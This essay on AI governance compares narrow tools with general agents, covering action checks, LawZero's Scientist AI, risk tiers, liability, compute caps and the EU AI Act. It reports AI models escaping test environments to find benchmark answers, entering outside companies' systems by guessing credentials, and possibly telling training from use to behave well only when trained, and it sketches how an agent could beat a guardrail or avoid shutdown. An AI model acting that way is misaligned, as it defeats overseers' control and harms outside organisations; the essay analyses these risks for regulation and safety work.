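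Even for a fixed job, about a quarter of the rules were hard to enforce with code. Code can't reliably tell whether an agent has made something up, and a rule against offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it depends on what counts as asking. Programmers can sometimes use a cruder rule instead. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", which is enforceable but would annoy many customers.

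The medical rules are also less realistic than the others, because the researchers had a language model write them. Ten of the enforceable rules needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital would have to supply that knowledge and keep it up to date.

Rules about single actions can miss harm that builds up. If refunds above $50 need a manager's approval, an agent could still issue ten refunds of $49 to the same customer unless the code also limits the total. Checks also cover only the actions that pass through them. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 got out of a restricted test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the checks out. Checks suit a company that hosts its own agent and wants to keep it to one job. An airline agent with good checks is narrow,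 but it is still an agent.

### Scientist AI

Filtering and rules both make a system safer by making it less general. Bengio and his colleagues want a system that is general but has no goals. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build one. The system is modeled on an ideal scientist who understands how the world works but has no preference about what happens in it.

The 2025 proposal has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and gives each one a probability. An inference machine uses the theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. It considers every theory in proportion to how likely that theory is:

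P(answer given data) = sum over all theories of P(theory given data) × P(answer given theory)

Averaging over theories matters most when the most likely theory implies little risk. For example, one theory about a proposed experiment might have a 90% probability and imply a 1% chance of an accident, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 60% chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7%, but a system that relied only on the more likely theory would estimate it at 1%. No computer can list every theory about the world, so a real system would have to approximate this sum, and its risk estimate could be badly wrong if the approximation were poor.

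LawZero expects to use Scientist AI in three ways. It could help researchers make discoveries by proposing explanations and estimating which are right. It could serve as a guardrail on agents by estimating the chance that an action would do harm, so that other software can block it if the chance is too high. It could also help people understand the risks of advanced AI and how to avoid them, including whether anyone can build a powerful agent safely.

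### How it is supposed to avoid goals

A newer LawZero overview treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the means a system has of affecting the world. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The overview describes a design with a generator, which comes up with ideas, and a neutral estimator, which judges how probable they are. The generator can be creative because nothing it proposes counts until the estimator has assessed it.

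LawZero's training plan has two features meant to keep the system from developing goals. One is "contextualization". Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and people write to persuade, flatter and deceive. LawZero would rewrite the training data to separate facts from statements about them. A sentence praising a drug in an advertisement would be rewritten to say that an advertiser praised the drug. The system could then use the advertisement as evidence about the advertiser and estimate separately whether the drug works.

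The other feature is "consequence invariance", which means that training never gives the system feedback about the effects of its answers. This is meant to prevent the problem of the navigation app that learns to persuade drivers. If the app's score depends only on how well its predictions fit data that it can't influence, persuading drivers doesn't raise its score.

This is a more specific account than Karnofsky's of how a tool could have no goals, but it is still mostly a design. LawZero's research summary includes no test of a complete Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" at scale.

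In one of LawZero's published experiments on existing language models, researchers altered a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had altered. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered with perfect accuracy. With a few examples, they also learned to distinguish switching off part of the activity, which some developers do during training, from adding random noise, which some do when the model is in use.

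A model that can tell these apart might be able to tell when it is being trained, and could then behave well only during training. The researchers raise this possibility but did not observe it. The experiment gives a reason to want systems with no motive to behave differently during training, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI would lack that motive.

### Objections to Scientist AI

The proposal seems to need a clear line between agents and non-agents, but there may not be one. Drexler saw no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and Gwern argued that even a system that only learns has to choose what to compute. A generator that searches for good theories is at least pursuing better explanations. LawZero accepts that agency comes in degrees. It replies, in effect, that searching for explanations about the world differs from having the goal of changing it, and that training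 can produce one without the other. That is a reasonable aim, but researchers can't yet certify that a trained network has no hidden goals, so they would have to rely more on the training method than on inspecting the result.

A guardrail might also fail against an agent much more capable than itself. If it overlooks one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that keeps proposing different harmful actions has about a 63% chance of getting one through in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). People could shut the agent down after its tenth attempt, which would reduce the chance to about 1%. But if the agent has a copy of the guardrail to practise on, it can search in private and propose only an action that passes. LawZero's averaging over theories should make the estimates more cautious, but nobody has shown that it would protect against such an agent.

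Predictions can change what they predict. In Yudkowsky's example, a patient gives up after hearing that an illness is hopeless. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of collapse if its customers read a forecast of 10%, and a 99% chance if they read a forecast of 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the first has an average squared error of 0.09 and the second about 0.01. Training that scores forecasts by squared error on real outcomes would therefore favour the second forecast, which makes collapse almost certain.

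Consequence invariance would remove that incentive, because the system would never be scored on an outcome it had influenced. But it wouldn't settle which of the two accurate forecasts to publish. Users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, but that isn't what a bank needs to know if it intends to act on the forecast. The problem is smaller for a guardrail, whose estimates go to software and not to the public.

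A scaffold could turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio's supporters can reply that the goal would then come from a person and be written where others can read it, and that the same system could estimate the harm from each step. This would reduce the risk of hidden goals, but the risk of misuse would remain, so the developer would have to guard the weights closely. Under Aguirre's wording, a Scientist AI that a short program could turn into an agent would already count as strongly autonomous.

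Finally, Scientist AI may arrive too late. Companies are already selling capable general agents, and customers want them, while LawZero is still working on components. A non-agent released in several years would have to compete with agents that had improved in the meantime. The delay would matter least if Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, because companies could add it to the agents they already run instead of giving them up. The guardrail would need to produce its estimates quickly enough and avoid blocking too much legitimate work. LawZero has not yet shown how well a finished system would do either.

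## What would safety standards for narrow tools require?

Nobody can yet certify that a trained network has no goals, so a regulator that wants to treat narrow tools more lightly than general agents needs another way to tell them apart. It also has to decide what evidence developers must provide for each kind. The Future of Life Institute proposed a scheme in February 2025, and Aguirre published his own version a month later.

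Both versions count how many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) a system has to a high degree. The count determines the system's risk tier, from RT0 to RT3, and the duties get stricter with each tier. The top tier, RT4, depends only on computing power. The Institute compares these tiers to the five-tier American classification of drugs.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment (Institute) | Duty before deployment (Aguirre) |
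|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong in one | None | Qualitative guarantees: safety audits by national authorities | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Quantitative guarantees: an approved assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level | An approved safety case for the same claim, plus independent audits |
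| RT3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal guarantees: certified mathematical verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent off-switch and resistance to misuse | A safety case that the risk is below an authorised level and that the system meets similar requirements, plus alignment with human values |
| RT4 | Over 10^27 operations to train, or 10^20 per second to run | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

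A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include mathematical proof, test results, design documents and the record of earlier versions. Aguirre asks for a safety case in RT3, while the Institute asks for formal proof. He also gives regulators more discretion in RT1.

Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks the developer didn't train for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong capability means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, and a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. GPT-4 was general but did not meet the capability standard, so it would be in RT1. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned several games without being given the rules, counts as strong in both and would need at least RT2.

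### Three kinds of guarantee

A qualitative guarantee is an expert judgement without a number. Auditors try to make the system fail, sometimes using only its outputs ("black-box" testing) and sometimes with access to its inner workings ("white-box" testing). They can find faults that the developer missed, but a clean report means only that these auditors found no faults in the time they had.

A quantitative guarantee sets an upper limit on the chance of harm. For very rare failures, developers usually have to combine several estimates. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one job out of 1,000, and monitoring software misses one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, a harmful attempt gets past the monitor in one job out of 100,000. But if the agent misbehaves mainly in situations that the monitor handles badly, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. The developer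 has to justify the assumption of independence as well as the two numbers.

How strict RT2 is would depend on what counts as "major" harm and how much risk authorities should accept, but neither version of the tiers specifies these.

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. For example, the specification for a program that refunds tickets might say that no refund may exceed the ticket's price. Testers could try a million refunds and still miss one that breaks this rule. A proof based on the code covers every possible ticket and request, and separate software can check each step.

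Aguirre wrote in 2025 that people could do this only for quite short programs and simple properties. He hoped that AI would make it possible for more complex programs, such as the software "wrappers" around a model, and even for AI itself. The Institute instead suggests having AI systems write ordinary code that does what a neural network has learned to do. People would then deploy the code, with its proof, in place of the network.

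AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, so finding proofs may soon be easier than writing the specification, which is still hard. The Institute wants proof that an RT3 system will never resist being turned off. Programmers can state part of this precisely, for example that the program sends no more commands after the off signal arrives. But an agent could persuade its operator not to send the signal, or start a copy of itself on another company's server beforehand. To rule those out, the specification would have to define persuasion and describe people and machines outside the program. If that description leaves something out, the system can still fail even though the proof is correct.

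A limited proof is still worth having because it completely removes one kind of failure. It makes sense to prove what people can about the software around the model, such as the off-switch and the checks on individual actions, and to rely on tests and restricted access for the rest. A safety case can combine proofs, tests and access restrictions, so Aguirre's version looks more workable than the Institute's.

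### The nuclear comparison

The Institute models its quantitative tier on the one-in-a-million limit that it says American nuclear plants must meet for meltdowns. The regulator's own history contradicts this. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these figures:

| Event | Benchmark, per reactor per year |
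|---|---|
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A meltdown belongs in the first row, so the Institute's figure is a hundred times too strict. If 100 reactors each exactly met the benchmark, there would be about one core-damage accident per century on average. The one-in-a-million figure is for much rarer accidents that also release a large amount of radioactive material.

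A nuclear plant has to comply with detailed rules on design, construction, testing and operation, but it doesn't have to meet these benchmarks to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the safety goals mainly to judge whether those rules are good enough. It decided in 1990 that estimates of reactor risk were too uncertain to use as licensing standards, and about ten years later it instructed its staff to write into the policy that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Newer reactor designs have estimated risks at least ten times lower than those of operating plants, but the commission declined to require them to meet the industry's stricter target.

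An AI law that made a risk estimate a condition of sale would therefore go further than American nuclear regulation. It would also come earlier in the technology's history. Regulators had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. Before then they relied on cautious assumptions, strong containment buildings and sites away from cities. Even with the new method, the NRC's staff spent years trying to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993. A regulator defining "major harm" from AI could easily have the same trouble.

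Nuclear regulation offers one way to choose an authorised level of risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people already face. For someone living near a plant, that is about one in two million per year. A regulator could set a limit for driverless cars in the same way, by comparing them with human drivers. This would be much harder for a general agent, because there is no existing rate of harm to compare it with.

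### Strict liability and safe harbours

Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to taking effect. While new regulation is being developed, he wants legislators to change who pays when an AI system does harm, which they could do without detailed technical standards.

An American who sues over harm from an AI system normally has to show that a particular company was at fault. Aguirre would apply two stricter rules to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Under strict liability, the company is responsible even if it was careful, as the law already requires for explosives and wild animals. Under joint and several liability, everyone responsible for the product is liable to the victim, and they divide the damages among themselves. If an agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital wouldn't have to work out whether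 the model, the scaffold or the hosting company had caused it.

Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by qualifying for a "safe harbour". Any one of these would be enough:

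- The system is small, which means it uses at most a tenth of the computation allowed by the caps in RT4.
- It is weak, performing below human experts at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, with little ability to act even after modest modification.
- A proof or risk analysis shows that it is safe, secure and controllable.

For most of these, the developer would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. For the small-system safe harbour, the developer would only have to supply credible estimates of the system's computation.

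The scheme would give developers a financial reason to build narrow systems. Suppose a general agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in damage, and victims could prove fault in only one case out of five. The developer's expected cost would be $200,000 a year under ordinary liability and $1 million under strict liability, so making the system narrow enough to qualify for ordinary liability would save $800,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule could influence a product's design before any regulator inspects it.

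This incentive fails for the worst harms. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so its shareholders have no financial reason to care about the last $990 billion. Personal penalties for executives help somewhat. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks to the public, and he wants the tiers to take over as regulators develop them.

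### Sorting four systems

The tiers are easiest to judge by looking at particular cases. The Institute itself puts AlphaFold in RT1. The other classifications below come from applying its definitions to a hypothetical model that designs pathogens as well as an expert, a driverless car that drives as well as an expert, and a leading agent of late 2026.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Tier |
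|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT1 |
| Pathogen-design model | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT1 |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong | RT2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, running as an agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT3 |

The car's place in RT2 seems reasonable. The maker would register the car before training and then show that the risk of major harm was below the authorised level. A company could realistically meet this duty because cars have a limited job and can be compared with human drivers' safety record.

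The agent's classification is also fairly clear. Claude Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours in METR's tests. Today's leading models are much better than OpenAI's o3, which the Institute already counted as general and capable. The definition of "strong" requires expert performance across a broad range of tasks, not all of them. This weakens the argument a company could make that its agent isn't "AGI", the term used in the trigger for RT3, because it fails at many jobs people can do.

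Under the Institute's version, Anthropic would then have to supply a formal proof that the agent is controllable. That is a far larger task than proving something about a short program, because the agent's behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read as code. For now, the duty would probably amount to a ban on leading agents, although companies could keep offering the same models as chatbots in RT2 if they met the requirements there. (Aguirre's wording would leave many of those chatbots in RT3, because they are easy to turn into agents.)

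The Institute may consider this the right result, since it says nobody knows how to control AGI. But a legislature considering the standard should know that adopting it would probably take products off the market, as well as requiring more paperwork from companies.

### The pathogen-design model

The weakest part of the scheme is that it puts a pathogen-design model in the same tier as AlphaFold and in a lower tier than a car. The scheme rates a system by what it can do by itself, but the danger of a design tool depends on its subject and on who uses it. A pathogen-design model slightly below expert performance would be weak in all three properties, so it would fall in RT0, which imposes no duties, even if it were still good enough to help an attacker.

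The audits in RT1 would give some protection, because competent auditors would ask such a model for dangerous designs. But they come only before deployment, and the developer doesn't have to register the model before training it. An authority might not learn of the model until someone has published its weights, and the developer can't recall them after that. The liability scheme doesn't help much, because its strict rules apply only to systems with all three properties.

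Aguirre acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where he writes that an expert virology AI "should probably go in a higher tier" even if it is narrow and passive. He also allows for more scrutiny of other especially risky uses, but he doesn't say how a regulator would identify them.

One repair is to add a hazard test. A regulator could score each system from 0 to 3 for the worst harm a competent user could do with its output, and use either that score or the property count, whichever is higher:

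tier = max(number of strong properties, hazard score)

AlphaFold would stay in RT1 if its hazard score were 0 or 1. A pathogen-design model with a score of 3 would move to RT3, whether or not it reached expert level. RAND's ratings of biological tools suggest that experts can assign such scores, at least roughly, but someone would have to keep them up to date.

Moving the model up to RT3 wouldn't be enough, because most RT3 duties are meant for agents. For example, a permanent off-switch can't remove a harmful design that a user has already saved. A hazardous tool needs safeguards such as managed access, and probably a rule against publishing the weights. The hazard test should therefore change which duties apply as well as how strict they are. Because restrictions like these also slow legitimate research, a regulator would want to keep the list of hazardous tools short.

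### Deciding what counts as strong

A chess engine on a phone plays better than any human, so it meets the definition of strong capability. Taken literally, the Institute's version would require every national authority where people can use the engine to audit it. It would require the same for AlphaFold, whose database biologists can open almost anywhere. These audits would take a lot of work and add very little safety. Aguirre's version avoids the problem, because in RT1 a safety case is necessary only if the risk and use justify one. Countries could also agree to accept each other's audits.

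Companies would have an incentive to stay just below a threshold. For example, a company could avoid RT3 by making its agent ask for approval every 20 steps, then claiming that it is no longer strongly autonomous and belongs in RT2. This would make the product safer if users read the requests carefully, but not if they accept nearly all of them without looking.

Some vagueness in the definitions is unavoidable, and laws often use words like "reasonable" that courts and agencies make more precise over time. Aguirre expects companies, non-profits and government agencies to develop the definitions together. They could start with autonomy, which researchers can already measure roughly. If a tool has an approval button, a regulator could require the company to plant errors and test whether users catch them before approving.

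A yes-or-no threshold also loses information about how far a system exceeds it, so a system that barely qualifies on two properties is in a higher tier than one that far exceeds every human on a single property. Scores for each property would be more accurate, but they would make it harder for developers to predict their duties. Developers of narrow tools would probably suffer most from that uncertainty, because many of these tools come from small laboratories without lawyers.

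### The cap on computing power

RT4 bans any model that takes more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train or runs at more than 10^20 operations per second, so applying it doesn't require judging what a system can do. Aguirre estimates that the second limit corresponds to about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips working together. He describes the cap as a backstop against superintelligence and expects that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent dangerous AGI.

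The advantage of a cap is that governments could enforce it. Only a few companies design and make the specialised chips, and the chips can hold secret cryptographic keys. A regulator could use these keys to license a set amount of computation at a time, after which the chip would need new permission. The regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message. A chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

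Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that a cap of 10^27 training operations is now too high to restrict much. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that, 10^26 operations, to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and the cap would have allowed all of them.

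凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. He also said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOPs, the level at which Aguirre wanted companies to begin reporting their computation.

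The word "most" leaves room for larger models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that the figures were very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Other companies may also train less efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argues that a threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers and favour rich ones. McCandlish says it might affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

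Anthropic's figures create a more specific problem for Aguirre's liability scheme. Its safe harbour for small systems covers those trained with less than 10^26 operations, a tenth of the cap. A developer could therefore train a highly autonomous, general and capable agent with 9 × 10^25 operations, submit an estimate and escape strict liability, as long as the agent also ran below the matching speed limit, even though the scheme is meant for such agents. Aguirre's wording allows a lower threshold, and legislators would now need one. They could also deny this safe harbour to any system that is strong in all three properties.

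Aguirre's count would catch some models that a simpler count would miss, because it includes the computation behind any other model that supplied training data. If a company uses 8 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and 5 × 10^25 to train a small one on its outputs, the small model counts as 8.5 × 10^26. If each generation of models adds 10^26 operations and is trained on the previous one's outputs, the tenth generation reaches the cap without any single large training run. The count restarts only where a human has significantly changed the data, which regulators would have trouble checking.

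A fixed cap on computation will not work for long. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition that found the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^26 in about two and a half years. His proposal would let an international agency lower the cap in response, but a lower cap would cover more companies and smaller clusters of chips, which are harder to monitor.

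OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure closer to ability, which compares models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Scores on this measure improve when algorithms improve, even if computation stays the same. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The measure would also be of little use for narrow tools, because predicting English sentences doesn't show how well a tool can design a protein.

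A cap on computing power would restrict narrow tools less than general systems, because narrow tools are usually small. Biologists could still build tools like AlphaFold, but the cap would not stop someone from building a model that designs pathogens.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Some of these ideas have since attracted much wider political support. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) grew out of several workshops and a January meeting in New Orleans. It contains 33 principles and favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" over systems that replace people.

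Several principles resemble parts of the tiers. Powerful systems would need an off-switch, and developers would be barred from designing systems to resist shutdown, copy themselves or improve themselves without human involvement. Highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" would need independent review before development begins. Developers and the companies that deploy their systems would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. Superintelligence would stay prohibited until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe.

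The declaration has no tiers, compute cap or requirement for formal proof. It calls for early review when a system is autonomous and there is doubt about whether people can control it, so a driverless car with a reliable way to stop it might not need that review. It also has no clear rule for hazardous tools. One principle forbids designing AI to control weapons of mass destruction, but this doesn't cover a model that helps a person design a pathogen, because the model doesn't control the weapon.

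The signers disagree about much else. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the organisations. Individual supporters include Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who have argued for AI that makes workers more valuable.

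The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, which probably helped so many of them to sign. One supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, said some of the liability provisions would need more detail before becoming policy. Signatories who agree on requiring an off-switch could still disagree about whether a company must prove mathematically that it works.

A poll of 1,004 likely American voters suggests that most support the general direction of such standards. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 83% agreed that powerful systems must have an off-switch, and 77% wanted independent review of highly autonomous systems before development. When asked to choose between two visions, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated progress.

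The 80% figure probably overstates support for any particular law. The Institute sponsored the poll. Its preferred vision also included protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountability for companies, so someone who cared only about privacy might have chosen it. The results for individual principles are more useful, but the published questions don't cover whether voters would accept slower medical research or losing access to an agent they already use.

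## How do existing laws and technical standards treat tools and agents?

No government has adopted the Future of Life Institute's tiers, but several laws and standards already treat software differently depending on how narrow it is or who makes the decision. They were written mostly with hiring software, medical programs and cars in mind, so few of them use the words "tool" or "agent". Some are binding and some are voluntary. Parts of the European Union's AI Act, the most detailed of them, do not apply yet.

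### Narrow tasks in the AI Act

The AI Act places some of its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The second is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and policing. That list would cover a lot of harmless software, such as programs that only sort files for recruiters.

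Article 6(3) therefore exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must do at least one of these:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
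- prepare material for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications and uses software at several stages. The first row below follows an example from the Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*. The other rows apply the rule to new cases.

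| Software | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds duplicate applications | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished notes | Exempt | It improves completed human work |
| Scores each applicant's suitability for a recruiter to consider | High-risk | It profiles applicants |
| Scores applicants and invites the best ten to interview | High-risk | It profiles applicants and acts on the result |

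The last two programs have the same status, although only the second acts without a person. The European Commission gives a similar example from the courts, where a system estimates the risk of repeated domestic violence for a judge who is considering a restraining order. The judge makes the decision, but the system doesn't qualify for the exemption because it profiles people.

This part of the Act therefore supports only half of the case for tools. A system can be exempt because its task is narrow, but not just because a person makes the final decision. That seems sensible, because people often accept a machine's advice without checking it.

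A developer could try to qualify an agent for the exemption by dividing its work into small procedural steps. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines assess agents together if they coordinate through connected actions. Only a truly separable part that doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose can be left out. The duplicate finder would probably lose its exemption if it became an inseparable step in an agent that selects candidates.

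Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Article 6, as adopted in 2024, requires them to document their reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask for the documents. A provider that judges its own product too leniently may therefore not hear from a regulator until someone complains.

These rules are also behind schedule. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) did not come out until May. In July the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the text, gives 27 July as the date the law took effect.

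The Omnibus moved the start of the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The distinction in Article 6(3) is law, but as of December 2026 the duties from which it exempts narrow systems have not started.

### Oversight as a design requirement

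Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

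The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a more autonomous system generally needs stronger measures. Organisations that use the system must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. This helps, but it doesn't measure how well the overseers check, and the Act doesn't specify how many errors they should catch.

A stop button protects people less when a system acts quickly. A recruiter can ignore a bad score from a screening tool at any time before the interviews. If an agent sends 400 rejection emails in a minute, the recruiter can stop it only if they are watching, and can't recall the emails already sent. A developer who took the reference to autonomy in Article 14 of the EU AI Act seriously would add a delay or an approval step before emails go out.

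Article 14 is part of the high-risk rules, so it starts on the same delayed dates.

### Large models that are still narrow

The Act's rules for general-purpose models are further along. They apply to the trained model itself, whatever product contains it, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts these models with specialised ones, such as a model that finds faulty components on a production line.

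The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily test their models against that wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

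The range of tasks can override the indicator in either direction. The guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold:

| Model | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Generates music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
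| Plays chess or video games | No | No, if that is all it does well |
| Models the weather | No | No, if that is all it does well |

So in the EU a model can be very large and still count as narrow. This approach is closer to Aguirre's idea of generality than a threshold on computing power alone. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" and may replace it as technology changes. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

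The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

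A provider can argue that its model is an exception because it falls short of the most advanced models, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category. For example, OpenAI couldn't escape these duties just by promising that a leading model would only answer questions, because the promise would count only as a way of reducing the risk.

This approach has two gaps. One is that it can miss dangerous narrow models. A model trained with 10^24 operations to design virus genomes generates neither language nor images, so the indicator suggests it isn't general-purpose. The systemic-risk duties don't apply to it, however hazardous its subject, and Annex III doesn't list biological design either.

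The other gap is that the rules depend on training, although a scaffold can turn a model into an agent without further training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^24. A company that gives the same model a browser and a payment account uses no training computation. It may have duties as the maker of a *system*, but the heaviest of those depend on the system's purpose and haven't taken effect yet.

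### Agents that are still in testing

The biggest legal dispute about agents in Europe concerns unreleased ones. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face breach had escaped a test environment, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google Gemini model had also entered three real companies' systems, after guessing credentials it believed the test allowed it to use.

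The EU AI Act has several exceptions for research. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, includes the exception in Article 2(6) for models built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

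The Commission nevertheless told Soares that duties for the most advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its guidelines treat every later stage of the provider's own development as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a test in June is part of the lifecycle of the product that goes on sale in September.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. A company that never releases a model can argue there is no product to regulate.

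Under the Commission's guidance on the EU AI Act, a company can put a model on the market just by using it internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) similarly argues that companies can't assume in-house models are out of scope. This matters for the Hugging Face breach because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, but treats the research exception as a complex objection.

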